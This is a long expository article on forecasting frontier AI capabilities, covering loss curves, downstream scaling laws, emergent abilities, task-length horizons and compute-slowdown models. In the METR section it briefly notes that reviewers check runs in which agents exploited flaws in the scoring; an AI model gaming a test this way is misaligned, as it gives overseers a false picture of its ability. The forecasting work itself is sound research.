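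This fits an objection that gw (2026) raised on LessWrong in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then a model code-named Spud arrived around March 2026, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, OpenAI could quickly use the chips it had accumulated. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for another large run, since outside estimates put such runs at three to four months. gw considers this the default explanation, though not a certain one, and thinks METR should have included it.

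OpenAI's explanation is similar. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Evidence from Anthropic also points towards catching up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept falling.

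If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the fast rate should end once the company has used up its backlog of ideas and chips. If AI is increasingly designing the training methods, the rate could hold or even rise. Data up to the end of 2026 can't show which explanation is right, but catching up explains the timing with fewer assumptions. I would not extend a slope of 0.156 far beyond the next model or two.

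 The next base models should tell the two explanations apart.

### Whether the numbers can be compared

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's chart may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that it has little held-out data of this kind. A small test set makes each loss less precise, but every model is tested on the same set, so much of that error cancels when comparing models. Leakage would be more serious, because if newer models had trained on text that resembles the test code, their loss would fall without any gain in ability. Anthropic's curve partly addresses the concern, because it is based on different data and also seems to bend in 2026. Microsoft's result helps less. It shows that another company can get a plausible figure on OpenAI's test, but it covers only one model, so it can't show a trend.

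Changing the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also distort the curve. Suppose a file of 1,000 bytes makes 250 tokens, and a model's loss is 0.8 per token, or 200 in total. Another tokenizer cuts the same file into 200 longer tokens. A model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 200, but its loss per token is now 1.0. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead gives both models about 0.29 bits per byte, the unit Suleyman suggests for comparisons between companies.

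OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens. If the change cut the number of tokens by 5 percent, a model that would have scored 0.86 with the old tokenizer would score about 0.905 with the new one. OpenAI could then have made progress during the flat stretch before 2026 that the chart doesn't show, which would weaken the case that it had stalled. The switch came too early to have produced the steep fall of 2026.

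Bits per byte do not correct for differences in training data. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally able model trained mostly on novels. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off its chart because, given their training data, their loss on code is a poor guide to their general ability. Patel and Han varied the training data in their comparison of data and model improvements, so they could not rank the results by loss on one fixed text. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which gave noisier results. At 10^19 FLOP, data improvements raised compute efficiency 12-fold and model improvements raised it 3.7-fold, so the larger gain came from the changes that most disturb the measurement of loss.

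For these reasons, a loss of 0.8 may mean quite different things at two laboratories unless both use the same test, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. Even then, their training data may differ. Trends within one laboratory are safer to interpret, as long as its tokenizer and test set stay the same.

### Gains that loss does not register

Pretraining loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever the later training adds. The clearest figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower, and therefore better, loss of 0.876 but scores only 137, below both reasoning models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet show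 a smaller rise, from 130 to 133 to 140, at almost the same loss.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. OpenAI accepts the objection and notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing loss. But it replies that pretraining creates the abilities and later methods bring them out. For example, GPT-4 could already reason usefully in writing, which prompted OpenAI to develop the ability further.

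The figures are consistent with both views. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. Loss seems to predict capability among models with similar later training, which matches Kaplan's description of it as a tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. It fails to predict capability when the later training changes, as happened in 2024.

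This may also explain why capability indices show no bend in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens as well as in how well they predict one. Using many tokens better can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from reasoning before 2026 and mainly from pretraining afterwards, the loss curve would bend sharply while the index rose steadily. METR offers this as a hypothesis. For a forecaster, it means that the hypothetical developer's expected loss predicts only part of its next model's capability, and the rest depends on training for which no equally well-tested law exists.

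### Which ability comes at which loss

The strongest objection is that nobody predicted the loss at which any of these abilities would appear. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point soon after OpenAI's post, and OpenAI similarly says it was not at all clear beforehand that the abilities would arrive at those losses. The list matching abilities to losses was drawn up afterwards, from a handful of cases.

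Such a list can make the connection between loss and abilities look tighter than it is. Loss fell over the same years that reinforcement learning, tools and budgets per task all grew, so almost any measure of progress would line up with the arrival of new abilities. A model with a loss of 0.76 began solving open problems, but the loss may not have been the cause, and a model at 0.80 with better later training might have solved them too. Microsoft's MAI-2, at 0.819, could provide a small test. If loss determines what a model can do once its developer has brought out its abilities, MAI-2 should end up roughly as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

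OpenAI replies that loss is useful because it does not depend on knowing which abilities to look for. Benchmarks that separated GPT-2 from GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, while loss has stayed informative. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is at least made in advance, but "further transformative capabilities" is so vague that the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

So the hypothetical developer could use small runs to forecast its next model's loss fairly well before the new chips arrive, but still not know what to test the model for. OpenAI noticed the change in mathematics because it had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. Without those tests, the model's loss would have been the same, but the ability could have gone unnoticed until someone outside the company gave the model such a problem.

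## Test scores: how far compute predicts them, and whether abilities appear suddenly

A developer that can forecast its next model's loss still doesn't know how well the model will do mathematics or break into computers. Researchers measure such abilities with benchmarks. A downstream scaling law is a formula that predicts a benchmark score from compute or loss.

Scores are harder to predict than loss because they have a floor and a ceiling. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, a typical score stays near zero or chance over a long range, climbs steeply and then levels off. The simplest curve of this shape is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at x = 0. Because the curve is nearly flat at first, scores at chance level can't show when the climb will begin, as Epoch AI noted.

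### Predicting a score from a developer's own smaller models

The usual method has two steps. A forecaster predicts loss from compute, then uses smaller models to fit a curve that turns loss into a score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives this curve as

score ≈ a · σ(b · (L − l₀)) + c

where L is the loss on the benchmark itself, l₀ is the loss halfway up the climb, and a, b and c set the height, steepness and floor. Any error in the first step carries over into the second. On the steep part of the curve, a small error in loss becomes a large error in the score.

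Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss and go directly from compute to the score:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose the hypothetical developer's last tenfold increase in compute raised a score from 10 to 30 percent. The left side of the equation then fell from 2.30 to 1.20, about 52 percent of its earlier value. The next tenfold increase should shrink it by the same factor, to 0.63, which means a score of 53 percent.

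The Apple researchers fitted this law to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times as large. The average error over twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct law missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. These results are good, but the extrapolation was fairly short, less than the tenfold increase the hypothetical developer is planning. The researchers also excluded every run that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy, so the law can only be used for an ability that has already begun to show.

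A benchmark usually mixes easy and hard questions, so any formula that treats them alike can mispredict the score. Suppose a model's loss on the correct answer is 0.1 for one question and 4.0 for another. The model then gives the correct answers probabilities of 90 percent and 2 percent, which average 46 percent. But the average loss is 2.05, which converts to a probability of only 13 percent.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, deal with this by grouping questions of similar difficulty. They put each question to a series of small models 100 times per model and recorded how often each model solved it. Questions with similar records form a group, and each group gets its own curve:

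y = g + (1 − g) · e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

Here y is accuracy, g is the score from guessing, a and b determine how accuracy rises with compute, and c lowers the ceiling to allow for things like ambiguous questions. The method drops groups that show no usable trend and extrapolates the others. It then estimates the score on the full test from the score on the predictable part, using the relation between the two in existing models.

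The researchers used grouping and eight small models to predict a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks. The average error was 1.55 points and the largest was 2.68. For the same model, the two-step method had an average error of 5.29 points and a largest error of 9.39. Grouping was less accurate for a mixture-of-experts model, with an average error of 3.11 points and a largest error of 8.11.

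The last step of the method is a weak point for forecasts at the frontier. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, only about 53 percent of the questions were in the predictable part. The researchers estimated performance on the rest by using existing models of comparable strength, such as Qwen2-72B, to see how the two parts relate. A developer building the world's strongest model has no comparable model to use for this estimate.

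### Predicting a score from other people's models

Training a series of small models is expensive, and outsiders can't do it with a leading developer's methods. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that anyone can download instead. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, so a single curve through all these models would be poor. The researchers put an extra quantity in the middle:

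S = θ · log C + ν

σ⁻¹(E) = β · S + α

S is a short list of numbers describing a model's general capabilities, and E is the model's error rate on the task being predicted. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, but β and α are the same for all of them. A forecaster can calculate S from ordinary benchmark scores without knowing the model's compute, so the method also works for closed models such as GPT-4.

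Ruan and colleagues found that a single number per model accounts for nearly 80 percent of the variation in benchmark scores across 77 models from 21 families, and three numbers account for about 97 percent. They fitted their scaling laws to models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, then predicted the scores of stronger models much more accurately than they could have from compute alone. In May 2024 they published predictions for models that did not exist yet, and by September these had held up well on 20 new models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

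Forecasting the frontier requires a further step, since nobody knows the benchmark scores of a future model either. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, extrapolated a general capability score along a straight line and then converted it to a benchmark score with a sigmoid:

z = c · x + d

score = σ(e · z + f)

The starting point x is either compute or release date. The intermediate score z is either the single number that explains most of the variation in benchmark scores or an Elo rating, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers to other models' answers. The researchers fitted each version to older models and tested it on newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

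| Intermediate score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main benchmark component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably predicts well because it reflects both better algorithms and more compute. It is useful while algorithms improve and compute grows at their usual rates, but it is a poor predictor for the hypothetical developer, who wants to know what happens when compute changes. The test set was also small, and some test periods lasted only two months.

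### The forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo version to predict January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs in published software. They expected 54 percent from an agent with simple tools and 87 percent from the best-equipped agents. Most of this gap comes from elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33 percent with their simple tools and 62.2 percent in the best public system. For the same two kinds of agent, they predicted 55 and 66 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

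It is hard to tell from SWE-bench scores whether these forecasts were right. The 54 percent forecast applies to an agent limited to 50 messages and two million tokens, so results from better-equipped agents don't test it. The 87 percent forecast can be compared with leaderboards, but by 2026 they had become a doubtful measure of ability. That year OpenAI published its reasons for no longer using the benchmark, and *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) examines whether models have learned to solve the benchmark's tasks or have memorised them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of coding benchmarks, cites a March 2026 METR note on the many solutions that pass SWE-bench but would not be accepted into a project's code. A score near 87 percent would support the forecast, but it would be much weaker evidence of how well agents could do a software engineer's work.

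The forecast also left out the effect of reasoning models, which were new at the time. Pimpale and colleagues expected that these models might make progress faster than predicted.

### The best score a given budget can buy

The forecasts so far are mostly about what a typical model will score. Safeguards have to cope with the best model someone could make from the same compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this limit from about 7,000 models. Their curve is

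q = y₀ + h · σ(a + b · log C)

where y₀ is the floor and h is the height of the climb. They fitted it so that 98 percent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute score at or below q. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on hard mathematics and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions.

On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted so that 98% of one period's models scored below it, given their pretraining compute, also held for the next period, when between 96% and 100% of models fell below it. In mathematics the curve kept rising, so models with the same pretraining compute scored higher as later training improved. A forecast that is accurate for knowledge may therefore be out of date within months for reasoning.

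These checks covered only compute levels that the earlier models had already reached, so they show that the limit is fairly stable over time but not how well it extrapolates to larger runs. The example's 10^24 FLOP is also about 1/500 of Grok 4's estimated compute.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The dispute over sudden abilities began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which collected tasks, such as unscrambling words and multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller models scored at about the level of guessing and larger ones did far better. The paper called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results would not predict it. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, a developer could test every smaller model, find no dangerous abilities, and still build a larger model that has them.

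Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the scoring method creates the apparent jump in ability. They assume that a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with scale, and they note that many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each of an answer's n tokens right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability pⁿ. The same calculation applies to a 50-step task in which any mistake causes failure.

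| Accuracy per step | Average number of mistakes in 50 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 97% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

Accuracy per step improves by nine percentage points from top to bottom, while success on the task grows more than a hundredfold. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. A model with a success rate of 0.5 percent has about a 60 percent chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 such tasks.

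The formula is closely related to the direct law of Krajewski and colleagues. If −log p shrinks as a power of compute, then −log of the success rate does too, with the same exponent and a constant 50 times as large. The rise looks more sudden when the exponent is larger. Going from the first row of the table to the last takes about 110 times the compute with an exponent of 0.5, but several million times with an exponent near 0.15, as in the Chinchilla law.

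Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities can seem to appear suddenly because of how answers are scored. GPT-3 models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but they improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong digits instead. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the reported sudden abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also made ordinary image-recognition systems seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

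One reply is that partial credit may measure something other than whether a model can do the task. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on the word-unscrambling task, the number of tokens a model gets wrong correlates poorly with whether it finds the right word. A model can get fewer tokens wrong without getting closer to a usable answer. The 2022 paper on emergence also found three tasks on which scores still jumped under every available scoring rule, including several that gave partial credit.

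Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenge the premise of smooth improvement more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose as soon as loss began to fall. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, they also measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer. This probability can rise gradually, unlike a score that counts each answer as right or wrong, but it too stayed flat until about the same loss and then rose.

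Once someone has observed that the ability begins at a loss of 2.2, a developer using the same data and tokenizer can still forecast when its own model will reach that loss. But the first developer to reach a threshold has no earlier case to learn from.

Chance also affects whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many small models trained on addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data, yet when tested on longer numbers than they had practised, they often fell into two clusters, one good and one bad. By selecting different runs, the researchers could make progress with size look smooth or sudden. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers a mechanism. In its experiments, a model acquired an ability abruptly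 once it had learned which parts of the text to attend to, and larger models tended to learn this earlier and more often. When the researchers copied the learned attention pattern into an earlier version of the same model, the ability appeared there.

If frontier models also learn this way, a scaling law may be better at predicting the chance that a model learns an ability than whether a particular model will learn it. Suppose ten times the compute raises the chance that a model learns some skill from 20 to 70 percent. Average performance across many models then rises smoothly with compute, but a developer that can afford only one large run will get a model that either has the skill or lacks it.

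Schaeffer and colleagues were right that all-or-nothing scoring accounts for many reported jumps. But harm can be all-or-nothing too, which makes their argument less reassuring about danger. An intruder who gets 45 of 50 steps right hasn't broken in, so for such a task the jump from 0.5 to 61 percent is real. Forecasters who can score the individual steps may still get a warning long before the first complete success, though Du and colleagues show that even this kind of measure can stay flat until shortly before an ability appears.

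### How often the laws fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved in the smooth way a simple scaling law requires. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much, showed no trend or shot up suddenly. The methods described above would probably work on more than 39 percent of the tasks, because Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss and counted an S-shaped rise as a failure. Their result is still a reason not to assume that a task follows a scaling law before checking it.

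Measurement details can also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. They measured loss on either web text or program code, and this choice changed which collection seemed better on a question-answering task at a given loss. A common-sense task showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that offered fewer answer choices.

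Researchers disagree about how well loss predicts ability, even when the training data stay the same. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss had the same test scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a similar result from other researchers, which held when the model design and even the tokenizer changed, as long as the training data did not. But Xu and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones at the same loss on a Chinese exam benchmark. The schedule for adjusting the size of each training step also mattered. Any of these effects could make a forecast wrong if the hypothetical developer changes its methods between its small runs and its large one, as developers often do.

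Multiple-choice scores are particularly hard to predict, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 30 percent and none of the other three more than 25 percent. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 40 percent, but it has also learned a common misconception and gives one wrong option 45 percent, so it gets the question wrong. Predicting the score therefore requires forecasting how the probability of each wrong option changes, as well as that of the correct one. This is a practical problem for safety, because multiple-choice questions are an inexpensive way to test for dangerous knowledge. Developers can reduce the problem by recording the probabilities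 as well as the scores.

### Proxy measures for abilities that small models lack

When small models score zero on a task, a forecaster needs an easier version on which they score above zero. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) does this by giving models extra training on the task. The more training the models received, the weaker they could be and still show the ability. The researchers fitted a formula to this shift and extended it back to almost no extra training to predict when ordinary models would acquire the ability.

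van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the models alone and give them hints. A model might see the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. More help turns out to have much the same effect as more compute, so one formula can cover both:

accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l) · σ(β₁ · log C + β₂ · H + β₃))

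H is the amount of help, F is the score before the ability begins to show, and l and u are the lower and upper ends of the sigmoid. The forecaster fits the formula to small models at many levels of help and then sets H to zero for the large model.

In one series of models, scores on GSM8K without hints stayed near zero until training compute reached 10^22 FLOP. When the researchers showed the solutions with half the words hidden as hints, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored more than 7 percent. The forecast from the version with the stronger model, fitted only to runs of up to 10^20 FLOP, came within 3 points of the 25.9 percent scored by a model with a thousand times as much compute. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several series of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points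 to 4.3.

This is the most encouraging result for getting early warning of dangerous abilities, and it covers a much larger increase than the hypothetical developer's tenfold step. However, the method requires either someone who can write the solution or an existing stronger model to help. The main results also leave out series in which every model scored zero without hints. Those cases would show how often the method predicts an ability that doesn't arrive, which matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for safeguards in advance.

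### Which dangerous abilities give a warning

The easiest abilities to forecast are those that human experts have and current models already show in part. One example is exploiting familiar kinds of software flaw, because models score above zero on hacking exercises and a tester can write out the solutions and check each stage separately. Answering questions about laboratory methods is similar, especially if the tester records the probabilities the model assigns to the answers. If it keeps the same data and training methods, the hypothetical developer could hope to predict its larger model's scores on such tests to within about five points.

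Long operations, such as breaking into a network and staying there unnoticed, are harder to forecast even when a tester can score every step. Suppose the developer expects accuracy per step to rise from 95 to 97 percent on a 50-step operation. The success rate for the whole operation should then rise from about 8 to 22 percent. But if the 97 percent forecast is off by one point in either direction, the success rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 36 percent. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and can't be repaired. An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes raises its effective accuracy per step from 90 to 95 percent, and one that can also start again after a failure will succeed more often.

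The methods give no early signal of an ability that no model shows and for which nobody can write a solution, such as devising a kind of attack that no expert has thought of. They also help little with an ability that depends on a new training method, because the smaller models used for the forecast were trained without it. In both cases the developer has to test the new model itself, and should start during training, since the ability may appear abruptly between one saved version and the next.

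## Task length: how faster or slower growth in compute moves the dates

A benchmark stops being useful for forecasting once the best models get nearly everything right, which often takes only a few years. Forecasts to 2030 need a measure that models won't max out before then. Two candidates are the time horizon, which measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, and a capability index such as Epoch AI's. With either, a forecaster can extend the trend in past models' scores to estimate when future models will reach a given level, and how far that date moves if compute grows faster or slower.

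### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours.

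To get the human times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as

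P = σ(b · (log₂ H − log₂ t))

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, b is the steepness of the curve and H is the 50 percent horizon. Suppose an agent has an H of 10 hours and a b of 0.6. Its predicted success rate is 50 percent on a 10-hour task, 35 percent on a 20-hour task and 80 percent on a task of about 2 hours, which is its 80 percent horizon.

An agent's chance of success at its 50 percent horizon varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

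The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the trend's starting year. The last column below projects when the horizon would reach a month of human work, about 167 hours, at each rate, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes.

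| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year alone moves the date by seventeen months, before anyone has made an assumption about compute.

### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, addresses a different difficulty. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 have few informative tests in common, because the old tests are too easy for one and the new tests too hard for the other. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can still put them on one scale. Epoch AI used this formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

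P(model i answers question j) = σ(aⱼ · (θᵢ − bⱼ))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model one unit above a question's difficulty answers it 73 percent of the time, and a model two units above does so 88 percent of the time. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the recorded results at once. If models A and B took the same easy test, and B and C the same hard one, the fit can compare A with C. The ECI treats whole benchmarks much as this formula treats questions. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

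ECI points have no natural unit, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. A straight line on an ECI chart is partly a result of the formula used to calculate the scores.

On this scale GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 159 to 166. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to thirteen recent reasoning models, each of which had the highest score when it was released, and the line rises 14 points a year. It reaches about 169 in early December 2026, and the next model to set a record should score between 165 and 175. No model released in the two months after Fable 5 beat it in these data. By mid-August the record was two points below the line, well within the normal scatter.

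### Whether progress has sped up

A forecaster who extends a straight line needs to know whether the data still follow one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, the mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers compared eight kinds of curve, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at the date t₀. They fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and checked how well it predicted the results of models released in the following six months. Then they added the next data point and repeated the test.

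Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for models without reasoning training and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the future pace of progress remains uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI had estimated that progress sped up by 90 percent on the ECI from April 2024 and by 40 percent on METR's time horizon from October 2024.

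WeirdML was the only measure that a single straight line fitted best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. It also had only a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers easily and reinforcement learning works well. Forecasters shouldn't assume the same acceleration for tasks such as persuading people or planning a crime.

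The growth rate of a combined total can also change because the mix of companies in it shifts. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As the faster-growing company makes up more of the total, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate rises.

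### A model in which horizons follow compute

None of these trend lines has compute in it, so none can show what happens if compute slows down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supply the missing link with two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A · C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. The equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, rather than people, limit progress.

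They add two "stylized facts": the time horizon and total compute for research and development each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. To measure the growth in compute, they estimated OpenAI's compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about which chips the company used and how efficiently it used them.

The derivation takes three steps. Write g for the growth rate of a quantity. The first equation gives

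g_Y = ε · (g_C + g_A)

where ε, the elasticity, is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent and algorithms stay the same.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments grow at a steady rate g_E, this ratio levels off once its numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so that λ · g_E = β · g_A. Algorithms then improve at the rate (λ/β) · g_E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes only months at compute's current growth rate.

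If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute, both grow at the same rate g, and

g_Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g

Both g_Y and g were constant in the data, so ε must have been constant too. That is true only if F is a power law. If F stays a power law, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

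To check this, the researchers used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the models within each family differ in compute but not in algorithms. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores. A plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line with the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 90.6 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

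The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters fell as the models grew. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how little compute a run with a well-balanced ratio would have needed to reach the same loss, and used those figures in place of the actual compute. The fit improved to 94.9 percent, with an elasticity of 0.454.

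The researchers call this evidence limited because it comes from two families and other theories could produce the same straight line. Newer data pose a bigger problem. The derivation assumes that the horizon grows at a constant rate, but Epoch AI's April test found that the rate had risen. The model could still hold if reasoning training was a one-time change in method and the rate was constant before and after it. But the relation between compute growth and horizon growth would then have changed once already, for a reason that neither equation includes.

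### Ten times the compute, and the dates that follow

If the hypothetical developer uses ten times the compute for training and leaves its algorithms unchanged, its agents' time horizon grows by a factor of 10^0.454, or about 2.8. An agent that could do 10-hour tasks with a 50% success rate could then do 28-hour tasks at the same rate. That puts the developer about ten months ahead on the trend since 2019, or six and a half months ahead on the trend since 2023. The calculation has no separate term for the fourfold increase in memory, which matters only if the larger training run needs it.

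If the developer also runs ten times as many experiments, better algorithms eventually add to the gain. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of λ/β ≈ 0.95 for OpenAI, which raises the exponent to 0.454 × 1.95 ≈ 0.89 and the total gain to 7.7-fold. The earlier estimate of the developer's effective compute, 156 times the old level, gives a similar gain, about tenfold.

Either gain is smaller than it looks, because a developer whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year needs about two and a half years to get ten times the compute. In that time, the trend since 2019 would lengthen the horizon 25-fold. The measured trend is 3.6-fold growth a year, close to the 3.4-fold that the formula gives for OpenAI, whose compute has grown about fourfold a year. The developer's slower compute growth would therefore leave it behind the trend.

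Whitfill and colleagues applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. They project that agents able to complete one-month tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the simple trend. For agents that succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years.

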